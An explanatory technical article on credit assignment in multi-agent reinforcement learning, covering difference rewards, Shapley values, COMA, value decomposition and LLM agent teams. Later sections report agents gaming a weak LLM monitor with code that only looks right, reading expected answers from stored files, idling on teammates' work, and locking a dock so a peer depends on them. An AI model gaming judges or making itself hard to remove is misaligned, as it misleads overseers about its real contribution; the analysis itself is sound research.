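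The zeros are misleading as a measure of what the robots contributed. An engineer who removed both robots because each had a difference reward of 0 would lose all 10. If X were the only site, neither robot would have a reason to go as long as the other went reliably. The opposite error occurs when a task needs both robots, such as lifting a crate worth 10. Each robot then gets a difference reward of 10, so the credits add up to twice the team reward. If neither robot has yet learned to go to the crate, each gets 0 for going there alone.

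### What Shapley values fix and what they cost

Shapley values come from the economics of dividing a joint profit. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time in random order, and that each gets the amount by which the team's result rises when it joins. An agent's Shapley value is its average over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

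Here $N$ is the whole team, $C$ is a group that does not include agent $i$, and $v(C)$ is the result when only $C$ takes part. When both robots go to X, the first to join adds 10 and the second adds 0, so each has a value of 5. Each also gets 5 for the crate. The values always add up to the team's result, interchangeable agents get equal shares, and an agent that never adds anything gets 0.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of computation. *Shapley Q-value* (2019) notes that $n$ agents form $2^n - 1$ groups to evaluate, which is 1,023 for ten agents and more than a million for twenty. *Collective eXplainable AI* (2021) adds that each group needs several episodes if the environment is random. Researchers therefore sample some groups or consider only agents that interact closely. According to *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), these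 shortcuts lose some of the properties that make Shapley values attractive, such as adding up exactly.

A fair division can also be a bad incentive. When B moves from X to Y, the team gains 4, but B's Shapley value falls from 5 to 4, so a robot trained to maximise its Shapley value would stay at X. B's value falls because it equals the team reward minus A's value, and A's value rises from 5 to 10 when B leaves. The difference reward avoids this problem because the term it subtracts doesn't depend on B's own action.

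*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) relies on a theorem that Shapley values give a stable division in convex games, where an agent adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it. Redundant robots break this condition, since a second robot doing the same job adds less than the first. Shapley values are therefore better suited to judging a finished team's members than to training them, at least where agents can duplicate each other's work.

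Unlike the Shapley value, some methods described as Shapley-based can give no credit to agents whose contributions overlap. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language models with what it calls Shapley-based credit, but it approximates each worker's credit with a difference reward, masking only that worker and measuring how much the team's accuracy reward falls. If two workers both supply the fact that the answer needs, each gets a credit of 0. The planner that assigned the work gets a share of the workers' positive credits, so it would get nothing from these two either.

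### COMA: a difference reward from a learned critic

A difference reward requires a payoff formula or a simulator that the engineer can reset to a given moment. The video game StarCraft offered neither when Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used it to train teams of fighting units. Their method, COMA, estimates the missing results instead:

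1. A central critic receives the state of the game and the actions of all agents, and estimates the team's return $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$.
2. For each agent in turn, the critic estimates the return for every action that agent could have taken, with its peers' current actions held fixed.
3. The average of these estimates, weighted by the agent's own policy, serves as the baseline:

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, Q\big(s,(a_{-i}, a')\big)$$

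4. The policy gradient uses this advantage in place of the team's return.

Suppose A has gone to X, and B goes to X with probability 0.75 and to Y with probability 0.25. With an accurate critic, B's baseline is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 14 = 11$. The advantage is −1 for X and +3 for Y, so the update makes B more likely to choose Y. If a third robot had earned 50 somewhere else, B's action values and baseline would all rise by 50, leaving its advantages unchanged.

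The baseline takes the place of the default action, so nobody has to decide what "doing nothing" means. It changes whenever B's policy changes, but this does not bias the policy gradient. Given the peers' actions, its expected contribution is

$$b \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid h_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla \sum_{a} \pi_i(a \mid h_i) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

COMA holds the peers' actions fixed only for the current step. The critic estimates returns with all agents following their current policies afterwards, so its values include the peers' later reactions to B's choice. The design also keeps the network small. With five agents and ten actions each, it has ten outputs instead of the 100,000 needed for one per joint action.

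Redundant agents still get no credit. If X is the only site and both robots are there, each has an advantage of 0. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers baselines that average over the actions of a group that includes the agent. If each robot goes to X half the time and stays home otherwise, the pair's average result is 7.5, and each gets an advantage of 2.5 when both go. This baseline does not bias the gradient either, but it brings back some of the noise from the partner's actions.

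Foerster and colleagues tested COMA in four small battles against the game's built-in opponent. The table shows average win rates in percent. Under the hand-written rules, units ran forward and attacked one enemy at a time.

| Team | Hand-written rules | Better of two independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
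| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

Adding the counterfactual baseline to a central critic improved results by 4 to 10 percentage points. In three of the four battles, the central critic accounted for more of the improvement over independent learners than the baseline did. The hand-written rules beat all the learners in the mixed battle.

Amato describes COMA as very influential but no longer widely used, because newer methods tend to outperform it. One of these, MAPPO, has a central critic and limits the size of each policy update, but does not use the counterfactual baseline. An agent-specific baseline is evidently not necessary for good results on common tests. Amato also points out that COMA's critic wrongly receives the state of the game instead of the agents' histories. Agents act on what they have seen, so the same state can have different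 values depending on their histories.

Kuba and colleagues give another reason for COMA's difficulties. They prove that its baseline removes the team's size from the bound on extra variance, but the noise from the agent's own exploration remains. In their example, an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, worth 2, 1 and 100 respectively. COMA's baseline is 11.7, which gives the gradient a variance of 1,015. A baseline of about 43.7, which gives more weight to rare actions, reduces the variance to 673. This change improved COMA in three later StarCraft battles.

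### Splitting the value instead of the reward

The main alternative, value decomposition, never computes a counterfactual. In value decomposition networks (VDN), each agent has its own action values, and training adjusts them until their sum predicts the team's return:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i)$$

Each agent can then pick its own highest-valued action, and together these choices maximise the sum. QMIX replaces the sum with a network that can combine the values in more complicated ways, as long as raising one agent's value never lowers the total. The agents need this network only during training.

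This works badly when an agent's best action depends on what a peer does at the same moment. If the two inspection robots try every combination equally often, the closest additive fit predicts 13.5 for both going to X, 10.5 for splitting up and 7.5 for both going to Y. So both robots go to X, and the team gets 10 instead of 14. But if A goes to X in more than about 71% of the training runs, the fit correctly gives B a higher value for Y. QMIX cannot represent this task exactly either, because B's better site changes with A's choice. QPLEX, a later method, can represent every case in which the agents' separate best choices together form the best joint choice. Amato ranks it among the best-performing methods of its kind.

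The individual values that VDN learns don't measure each agent's contribution. Only their sum has to match the team's return, so subtracting 5 from all of one agent's values and adding 5 to all of another's would not change any choice or prediction. An engineer therefore can't use these values to tell which robot is useful.

### Where exact credit ends

| Method | Exact if | Otherwise relies on |
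|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | A formula or a resettable simulator gives the result with the default action | An estimate of that result |
| Shapley values | The same is true for every group of agents | Sampled groups or learned values |
| COMA | The critic is exact | A learned critic |
| VDN and QMIX | The true values have the assumed form and training has found them | The closest fit to the training data |

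Repeated runs of an exact simulator average out any randomness in the environment, but a critic's errors, like those of a learned world model, do not average out. If the critic's error for action $a$ is $e(a)$, the error in COMA's advantage is

$$e(a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_i(a' \mid h_i)\, e(a')$$

An error that is the same for all of the agent's actions therefore cancels. Errors that differ between actions distort the advantages, and they are likely because the critic has been trained on some actions far more often than others. Suppose B has rarely tried Y, and the critic estimates the value of splitting up at 9 instead of 14. B's baseline is then 9.75, so the advantage is +0.25 for X and −0.75 for Y. The update makes Y less likely, which leaves the critic with even less data to correct its estimate.

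Teams of language models that communicate only in text offer an unusual chance to assign credit without a critic. In *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the system returns to a point in the recorded conversation, substitutes another message and lets the remaining agents finish the task. The resulting credit is correct on average if the record contains everything that affects what follows, or if the system resamples any random parts. An unrecorded change in an outside database would break this guarantee.

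Chen and colleagues tested how well different estimates ranked alternative messages in a team of two agents. Estimates from four reruns per message had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns, while two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other. A critic trained on the same runs reached 0.29. Training with the reruns led to a maths test score 8.28 percentage points higher than that of the stronger of two comparison methods.

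The noise in one message's credit does not depend directly on the number of agents. With four alternatives and four reruns of each, the variance of the credit is a third of the variance of a single result. But each message needs its own reruns, and dividing eight reruns among five messages gives each fewer than two, too few to compare alternatives.

Chen and colleagues also show that deleting an agent's message, instead of replacing it, makes later agents read something they would never normally see. This shifts the credit of all alternatives at that point by the same amount. The alternatives are still ranked correctly, but credits for different agents are no longer comparable.

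When reruns are impractical, *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) fits a simple model of the team reward to existing runs. The model has one term for each agent's action, and the agents act in a fixed order. An agent's credit includes the direct effect of its action and the effect on agents that act after it. In simple tests with 16 agents, the credits had a squared error 30 times lower than when every agent received the team reward. For language models learning to write code, the shortfall in reward during training was 61% smaller than with a shared reward.

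The error in these credits depends on how well the model fits, and an additive model can even give a credit the wrong sign. For the inspection robots, the additive model has the same fit as VDN. With A at X and B choosing at random, it credits B with +1.5 for joining A, while the true advantage is −2. Deshmukh and colleagues show that adding terms for pairs of agents can capture such interactions, but this means estimating more parameters.

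### Help that nobody sees

Credit is hard to assign when an agent cannot see that a peer has helped it. Malenfant and Richards (2025) built a small task to test this in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Two agents move on a grid, each with a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its own door, and both get another 1 if both doors open. To earn the shared reward, the first agent must drop the key after using it. The second finds the key on the floor and cannot tell whether anyone has held it before.

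Malenfant and Richards tested nine algorithms, including COMA, MAPPO, VDN and QMIX, and all of them ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. VDN and QMIX agents stopped dropping the key altogether. MAPPO agents learned to open their own doors and then kept the key. COMA agents still dropped it occasionally but did not open both doors. Malenfant and Richards link COMA's failure to instability in its counterfactual baseline, though they are not certain of the cause.

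They then gave some of the agents more information. Indicators of whether an agent's door was open and whether it held the key did not help, but showing each agent its own previous action helped one method, a plain policy gradient with a separate critic for each agent. Its agents had a memory, so they could now connect the group reward with having dropped the key earlier. They opened both doors far more often than random agents, though how often they did so varied widely during training. COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed with the same information.

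In the version published in 2026, Malenfant and Richards reduced these swings by adding a term that corrects the gradient for the other agent's learning, which affects the group reward. The steadiest variant uses only the agent's own policy, assuming that both agents should end up with the same one. It also requires the agent to know which part of its reward is for the group. Rewarding agents directly for dropping the key after opening their doors sped up learning, but penalising them for holding it too long seemed to make them avoid the key altogether.

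Hidden help doesn't explain all of the failures. VDN, QMIX and COMA also stopped opening individual doors, which a single agent can learn to do, so something more basic went wrong in their training. The algorithms also had different networks and learning rates, so the strongest evidence comes from comparing the plain policy gradient with and without the agent's previous action as an input, where the added information is the main difference. This comparison suggests that the giver needs to remember its own act, even if the receiver never finds out about it.

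An exact counterfactual would not fully solve the problem. An engineer could rerun an episode with the first agent keeping the key instead of dropping it, and see whether the group reward disappears. But early in training the second agent has not learned to use the key, so the group gets no reward either way and the first agent gets no credit for dropping it.

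## Team rewards that teach agents to idle or to game the judge

In the task with the hidden key, an agent could help its partner and get no credit. A team reward can instead wrongly credit an agent for its partner's work, and the agent may then learn to do nothing. When a language model judges the team's work, agents may also learn to get higher scores from the model without doing the task any better.

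### How a team reward teaches idleness

Suppose robots A and B each receive a reward of 1 if either delivers the day's only parcel. B is early in its training and succeeds in 10% of its attempts. The table shows how often the team succeeds.

| Situation | B idles | B tries |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds in 20% of runs | 20% | 28% |
| A succeeds in 80% of runs | 80% | 82% |
| A succeeds in 80% of runs, but only 70% when B gets in its way | 80% | 73% |

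In the second row, suppose B tries in half of its runs, so that the team succeeds in 81% of them. When B idles, A usually delivers anyway. Each of these successes has an advantage of +0.19 and makes idling more likely. The rarer failures have an advantage of −0.81 and just outweigh the successes, so idling has an average advantage of −0.01. Trying therefore earns slightly more team reward, but B needs about 3,100 runs of each kind before the difference reaches twice its standard error, compared with about 230 with the less competent partner in the first row. If an attempt also uses battery charge worth 0.03, B earns more by idling.

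In the third row, idling is better for the team because B's attempts disturb A. Trying would help the team only if B succeeded more than a third of the time, and B cannot reach that level without practice. Exact credit assignment doesn't help, because the difference reward for trying is −0.07, which correctly discourages it. B has to practise somewhere it can't disturb A.

In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) observed what they called the lazy agent problem. When they trained a single network to control two agents, one agent learned something useful and the other stopped exploring, because its exploration lowered the team's reward. They compare this to a football team rewarded for every goal. The weaker striker's shots are worse on average than the better striker's, so the weaker striker learns not to shoot.

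Splitting the team's value between the agents, as VDN does, improved results but did not always prevent laziness. In one task, two agents had to fetch items through a single narrow corridor, where they could block each other. One agent became lazy when each had its own network, but they learned the task perfectly when they shared a network that took each agent's role as an extra input. Sharing a network makes it hard for one agent to stay incompetent, since both use whatever either has learned. Sharing worked less well in a task where one agent's rewards were ten times as large as the other's.

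### A planner and a reasoner

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found that agents that take turns also idle, even though a useless message makes the next agent's work harder. They studied an existing method that trains a planner, which breaks a maths problem into steps, together with a reasoner, which does the calculations. Both use the same language model with different instructions, and every turn of their conversation gets the same credit for the final answer.

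In one example, the task is to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner does the whole calculation itself, overlooks the second E and arrives at 2,520. The reasoner returns a blank and then, when asked for the final answer, writes 2,520. The correct answer is 1,260, which the reasoner could have found by checking the letters.

To measure a message's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to it and compared the model's probabilities for the next message with and without the block. They used the KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoner's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's kept growing.

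| Set-up, with a 7-billion-parameter model | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| Planner and reasoner before training | 75.0% |
| After training on the team reward | 74.4% |
| The same, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% |
| Full remedy | 78.4% |

The full remedy stops dividing by the number of turns in the loss and adds a reward for messages that influence the next one. (The subtraction in the printed formula for influence is reversed, presumably a misprint, and would reward messages that make no difference.) The remedy also lets the reasoner discard its earlier replies and start again. A restart earns a reward if hiding those replies makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

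MATH500 has 500 problems, so the fall from 75.0% to 74.4% is three problems and could easily be chance. The comparison with a single model is more informative. Averaged over seven maths tests, the team trained on the shared reward scored 52.0%, a single model trained with GRPO scored 55.1%, and the team with the full remedy scored 58.4%. The ranking was the same with a 14-billion-parameter model. But the model in the full remedy had first learned how to restart by training on examples written with the help of a stronger model, GPT-4o, so the reward changes may not account for the whole gain.

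### The bias from dividing by the number of turns

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss, which averages over the turns in a conversation and so divides each turn's update by the number of turns, $T$. Suppose two conversations both reach the correct answer and have an advantage of +1. In the first, the reasoner sends a blank message and the conversation ends after two turns, so each turn's update is divided by 2. In the second, the reasoner does some of the work and the conversation takes four turns, so each turn's update is divided by 4.

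$$\text{two turns: } \frac{+1}{2} = 0.5 \text{ per turn} \qquad\qquad \text{four turns: } \frac{+1}{4} = 0.25 \text{ per turn}$$

The blank reply gets twice as much reinforcement as the useful one. In general, when two conversations are equally successful, turns in the shorter one get more reinforcement, unless the longer one's turns have large enough updates before the division to compensate. In the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies were consistently shorter than the others.

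Zhang and colleagues write that the division also favours short conversations among failures, but their formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn gets −0.5 in the short conversation and −0.25 in the long one, so the short failure is penalised more. The division therefore encourages the reasoner to idle mainly when the plan is already good. Suppose half of all conversations about a problem succeed, but after a good plan 90% succeed whether the reasoner idles or works. Both replies then have an average advantage of +0.8, which the division reduces to +0.4 for idling and +0.2 for working. After a bad plan, if 10% succeed either way, idling gets −0.4 and working gets −0.2, so the update favours working.

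This bias is a flaw in the loss and is separate from free-riding. A single model that solved problems over several turns would have the same bias, even if every turn received exactly the right credit. Deleting the division removes the bias but not free-riding, because a blank reply still gets a positive advantage whenever the planner solves the problem alone.

Both parts of the remedy seem to matter. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, the full remedy scored 52.3%. Restoring the division lowered this to 47.9%, and dropping the reward for influence lowered it to 45.3%. The original method scored 42.6%.

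### Crediting an agent for the difference it makes

Difference rewards are a more direct response to free-riding. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, apply them to a team of two language models. The Thinker writes out some reasoning, and the Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For each problem, the team makes four attempts, and the Solver also answers four times without seeing the Thinker's text. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the Solver's reward alone:

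- If the team is right and the Solver alone is wrong, the credit is +1.
- If both are right or both are wrong, it is 0.
- If the team is wrong and the Solver alone is right, it is −1.

The Solver needs another rule, because without it there is no final answer to compare with. Its credit is a mixture of the team's result and its own result alone, each first put on a common scale:

$$r_{\text{Solver}} = g\,z_{\text{team}} + (1-g)\,z_{\text{alone}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/\sigma}}$$

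Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the Thinker's credit. If the Thinker has made no difference on average, $g$ is 0.5. If it has helped, the Solver's training depends more on the team's result.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, in percent. All the trained teams used GRPO.

| Model for both agents | Untrained | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
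| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.2 | 51.8 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 74.4 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 46.4 | 78.0 | 79.4 |

Teams trained with a shared reward also achieved most of the improvement over the untrained teams. Counterfactual credit added 1.0 to 2.2 points. Including the other tests, it beat a shared reward in 13 of 18 comparisons. Its worst loss was on a test of 40 problems, where the 7-billion-parameter team scored 45.0%, below both the 57.5% it reached with a shared reward and its score before training. With a different optimiser, another team's MATH500 score fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each figure comes from a single run. Counterfactual credit also used more computation, because the Solver had to answer every problem alone as well.

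There is also reason to doubt that the Thinker's credit caused the gains. GRPO compares each attempt with the others on the same problem, which cancels any amount common to all their rewards. Suppose the Solver always succeeds alone and the team succeeds in three of four attempts. The shared rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the Thinker's credits are 0, 0, 0 and −1. GRPO converts both sets to +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure, so a Thinker that contributed nothing is still reinforced for the three successes. If the Solver alone is only sometimes right, the credits also vary by chance, regardless of what the Thinker wrote. The Solver's rule may explain some of the gains, and chance others.

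In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove that, on average, contribution-based credit pushes a team in the same direction as a shared reward and can help only by reducing noise. Reducing noise is still useful against idleness, because in the second row of the robot example B already had the right incentive but noise was hiding it.

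They also show that rewarding only the agent whose answer is chosen seems fair but is biased. In their systems, several agents answer and a router picks one answer. Suppose agent X is right 90% of the time, agent Y is right 60% of the time, and the router picks X. If Y learns a style that makes the router pick it instead, Y's expected reward rises by 0.6 while the team's falls by 0.3. These changes differ by 0.9, which is the expected reward X loses.

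In Ben-Gal and Tong's training experiment with nine agents and school-level maths problems, agents learned faster with contribution-based credit than with a shared reward, and contribution-based credit worked with twice the learning rate. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and a difference this large would arise by chance alone less than once in 10,000 experiments. This is better evidence for contribution-based credit than the single runs of Li and colleagues, although it concerns learning speed rather than idleness.

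A shared reward does not always fail. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains every agent in a language-model team on one collective advantage, and the agents still learn roles and a hierarchy that nobody programmed. But *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that an earlier method of this kind, a multi-agent version of GRPO, does not directly address free-riding. An agent can have a distinct role and still contribute little, so a designer still has to check each agent's contribution.

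### When a model judges the work

In the maths experiments, a program could check the final answer. For many other tasks, a language model has to judge the result, and agents can raise its score without improving their work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that changed an agent's wording until the judge's score rose, although the agent found defects no more precisely than before. In other runs, agents found the expected answers in stored files they could access. The researchers noticed because these agents passed a test case that was impossible to pass honestly.

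*Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a student project by Park at Stanford University, tested whether the rule for dividing credit affects such gaming. Three agents, each with 8 billion parameters, discussed programming tasks in a chat they were told was private. A weaker monitor with 3 billion parameters read the chat and the finished code and gave a score between 0 and 1, which was the only reward. A separate program ran the real tests, but neither the monitor nor the agents saw the results.

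Park compared three credit rules. Under the joint rule, every agent received the monitor's score. Under direct grading, the monitor also scored each agent separately. The third rule replaced one agent's messages with newly generated ones, kept the other agents' messages, and credited the agent with the change in the monitor's score. Park calls this rule COMA, although it has no critic. Overpayment is the monitor's average score minus the share of code that passed the tests. The table shows results on 50 tasks the agents had not trained on, with standard errors over five training runs.

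| Credit rule | Passed the tests | Monitor's score | Overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Joint reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Direct grading of each agent | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| COMA | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The monitor was easy to fool, giving failing code an average score of 0.61 and working code 0.73. For example, it gave 0.8 to a program that was supposed to count every occurrence of one string in another but missed overlapping ones. In its explanations, it praised the team's discussion and presentation. It hardly ever gave working code a low score, so agents lost little reward by writing code that only looked right.

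Park concludes that counterfactual credit is safer because it ties each agent's reward to its real effect. But the rule measures an agent's effect on the *monitor's score*. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as true quality $r$ plus a bias $B$ plus noise. If an agent does $a$ instead of $a'$, its expected counterfactual credit is

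$$\big[r(a) - r(a')\big] + \big[B(a) - B(a')\big]$$

Any bias that is the same in both cases cancels, such as a bonus for the neat formatting of a teammate's code. Biases that the agent itself exploits remain in its credit. If a confident summary raises the score by 0.15 without improving the code, the agent that adds it gets 0.15 of credit. By Ben-Gal and Tong's result, an exact version of this rule would push the team towards a higher score from the judge, just as a joint reward does. Less noise might even help agents find the judge's weaknesses sooner.

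COMA's agents may have gamed the monitor less for another reason: they had optimised its score less, which would fit their lower score of 0.63. Park writes that each agent's credit multiplies an advantage that the whole team shares. If the program did exactly this, COMA's updates would have been smaller, because changing one agent's messages usually changes the score only a little. Some updates would also have had the wrong sign, since a negative credit times a negative advantage is positive.

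The experiment is also small, with one pair of models and one type of task, and the difference in pass rates between COMA and the joint reward is only about 1.5 standard errors. Over 240 training steps, the pass rate on the training tasks rose by 0.15 with the joint reward and by 0.13 with COMA, but no rule raised the pass rate on the new tasks in the second half of training. Park does not report results on the new tasks before training, so COMA's higher pass rate might only mean that it hurt performance less.

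To look for free-riding, Park replaced one trained agent with the original model. The monitor's score barely changed, which Park takes as a sign of little free-riding. But the score would also barely change if each agent were redundant, or if training had not made the agents more useful.

No larger test of the same question seems to exist from 2026. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) surveys work on credit assignment for language models up to July 2026 and counts only 4 multi-agent methods among 56. Zhang also warns that a judge's score is only a proxy for an agent's contribution unless researchers have calibrated it against actual interventions.

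The evidence against grading each turn directly is no firmer. Zhang and colleagues added a reward model's grade for each turn, and training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, but their formula adds the grade to the importance weight instead of the advantage. With a large positive grade, GRPO's clipping rule would block the updates from successes but not those from failures, which could cause a collapse without any reward hacking.

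Li and colleagues tested a more cautious use of grades. Their agents grade themselves and each other, but the grades only adjust a reward of +1 or −1 from a program that checks the answer. The adjustment is at most 0.2, so a wrong answer never earns a positive reward. On most tests, the results were similar to those of a shared reward. However, the limit offers less protection than it seems to, because GRPO can magnify small differences in reward. If all four answers to a problem are correct and the adjusted rewards are 1.02, 1.00, 1.00 and 0.98, GRPO rescales them to advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. On problems that the team always solves, the grades therefore become the entire training signal. Adding the adjustment after the rescaling would keep it small.

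### Making the team depend on an agent

Counterfactual credit can mislead even when the reward is correct, because an agent's measured contribution grows if the others get worse without it. Suppose a Thinker and a Solver together solve 78% of problems, and the Solver alone solves 76%, so the Thinker contributes 2 percentage points. If the Solver comes to rely on the Thinker so heavily that it solves only 40% alone, the Thinker's contribution rises to 38 points, although the team still solves 78%.

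The training rule of Li and colleagues gives the Thinker no direct incentive to make the Solver dependent on it, because nothing the Thinker writes in an attempt affects the Solver's separate answer. But the Solver's rule could let such dependence grow, because $g$ rises with the Thinker's average contribution and the Solver then gets less credit for working alone. In this example, the weight on its own result would fall from about 0.49 to 0.36. After training, removing the Thinker lowered the scores of three teams by 1.4 to 4.6 points. This shows that the Solvers used the Thinker's text, but it could mean either that the text was useful or that the Solvers had become less able to work alone. Comparing the Solver's solo accuracy before and after training would distinguish the two.

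The incentive becomes direct when an agent sums its difference rewards over several actions. Suppose robot A can first lock the loading dock with a code only A knows, then deliver a parcel worth 10. If A leaves the dock open, robot B will deliver the parcel whenever A doesn't.

| A's first action | Difference reward for the first action | Difference reward for delivering | Total | Team result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
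| Leaves the dock open | 0 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Locks the dock | 0 | 10 − 0 = 10 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that maximises total credit learns to lock the dock, because the comparison for its second action starts with the dock already locked. Comparing whole episodes with and without A gives A a credit of 0 in both cases, since B would have delivered the parcel if A had not been there. COMA also avoids the problem, because it evaluates each action by the team's expected return and does not add up later credits. Locking the dock leaves that return at 10, so the action's advantage is 0.

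Even without a lock, the credit depends on what replaces the agent's contribution. If a team succeeds 50% of the time without a plan, 80% with the planner's usual plan and 70% with today's, then today's plan is worth +0.2 compared with silence and −0.1 compared with the usual plan. Zhang's survey treats these as different quantities. Using silence as the baseline also introduces the error that Chen and colleagues found when they deleted messages, and repeating the comparison does not reduce it. An engineer who uses such figures to decide which agents to keep may therefore favour those that have made themselves hard to remove.

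## Rewarding agents for their effect on others

The robot that locked the loading dock gained credit by leaving its peer with nothing to do, which nobody had intended. Some training methods deliberately reward agents for affecting their peers, because agents that respond to one another can coordinate. It is hard to tell help from harm, since locking a door can change a peer's behaviour as much as opening one.

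### The influence reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus $c_i$ to the reward $e_i$ that agent $i$ gets from the environment. The agent trains on $\alpha e_i + \beta c_i$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights ($\beta$ rises gradually to its full value during training) and

$$c_i = \sum_{j \neq i} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big[\,\pi_j(\cdot \mid a_i, h_j)\;\Big\|\;\sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\,\pi_j(\cdot \mid b, h_j)\Big]$$

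The first term in the brackets is peer $j$'s action probabilities given the action agent $i$ took. The second is the average of those probabilities over all the actions agent $i$ could have taken. The bonus is the KL divergence between them, so it is 0 if agent $i$'s action doesn't affect the peer's action probabilities.

Suppose robot A reaches the junction first and either drives on or waits, with equal probability. If A drives on, B takes the left aisle with probability 0.9. If A waits, B takes the right aisle with probability 0.9. On average B takes each aisle half the time, so driving on earns A a bonus of

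$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.368$$

Waiting also earns 0.368. The left aisle leads to the delivery point and the right aisle is a dead end, but B's reward does not appear in the formula, so A earns as much for misleading B as for guiding it.

The bonus also favours unpredictable agents. If A drives on in 90% of runs, it gets a bonus of 0.025 for driving on and 1.24 for waiting. If A always drives on, it gets no bonus, however closely B follows it.

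Jaques and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games that tempt individuals to be selfish. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if the agents pick them too fast. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

| Training | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 89 | 485 |
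| Earlier method that penalises unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence that each agent estimates itself | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the ordinary reward, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The earlier method requires agents to see each other's rewards, but influence agents don't need to. In the last version, they don't need access to each other's policies either, because each agent learns to predict its peers' actions from what it sees.

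The Harvest figures leave out runs in which one agent never learned to pick apples. These runs had very high group totals because more apples grew back with one fewer agent picking them, so a high total does not prove that the agents cooperated.

In one Cleanup run, the influential agent moved only when going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements whether there were apples outside their view. In a separate test, an agent could release a peer from a box or eat apples. It opened the box in 88% of episodes with the bonus and never without it. This shows that the bonus rewards large effects, but the agent had no equally large harmful effect to choose instead.

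Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative, but argue that messages avoid this problem because a listener that trains only on its own reward will ignore messages that don't help it. Listeners that were influenced more did tend to get more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The argument holds only if the listener has time to learn which messages are useful. A speaker that meets each listener only once could mislead it and still get the bonus.

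### Counting influence only when the team gains

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, try to filter out harmful influence. Their method also looks several steps ahead, since giving way to a teammate may pay off only later. It calculates the bonus during training as follows:

1. A learned model of the environment predicts the next few steps after the agent's actual action, and again after each of 64 alternatives. The peers' actions stay fixed for the first step, and after that all agents follow their current policies.
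2. The effect score $c_i$ measures how much the teammates' predicted situations, such as their positions or health, differ between the actual action and the alternatives.
3. A gate $g$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the score. It rises with the team's advantage, which a critic estimates from the task reward alone:

$$r_i^{\text{bonus}} = \lambda\, g(A_{\text{team}})\, c_i, \qquad A_{\text{team}} = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

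For example, clearing an aisle and blocking it might both have an effect score of 0.5. If the gate is 0.9 when the team gains and 0.1 when it loses, an agent earns $0.45\lambda$ for clearing the aisle and $0.05\lambda$ for blocking it.

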